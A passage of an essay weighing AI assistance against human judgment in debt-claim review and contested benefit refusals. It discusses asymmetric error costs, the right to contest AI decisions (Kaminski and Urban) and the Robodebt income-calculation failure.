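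But the two kinds of error aren't equally bad. A debt buyer can often correct its papers and try again, while a debtor may lose part of her wages to a judgment the court shouldn't have granted. If a missed defect is at least twice as bad as a wrongful rejection, even the unaided review was worthwhile. Someone has to choose that ratio, because it can't be derived from accuracy figures. The argument about hearing the parties matters less here because few defendants respond.

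The contested benefit refusal is the best case for keeping a person in charge. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging data-driven rules by how far they take account of the individual, how uncertain they are and how much harm they could do. A rule that fits most people who quit over a change of shifts may be wrong for a worker with no bus home, and losing her benefits could leave her unable to pay her rent.

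Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. That right would be worth little to the worker unless someone could consider a reason the system's designers hadn't expected. Huq replies that the law often lists the relevant facts in advance, and that even a vague standard turns into fixed rules after hundreds of similar cases. That may be true for most people who quit, but those who appeal are more likely to be people the usual rules don't fit.

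Not using AI would protect the worker from a refusal based on an invented precedent, but a hurried referee might then miss a real precedent in her favour that a search tool would have found. Replacing the referee would be easier to defend if the only dispute were whether she had earned enough to qualify, because a program can add up wages. Even then, someone would have to confirm that the program applied the right rule, since Robodebt's income calculation applied the wrong one.
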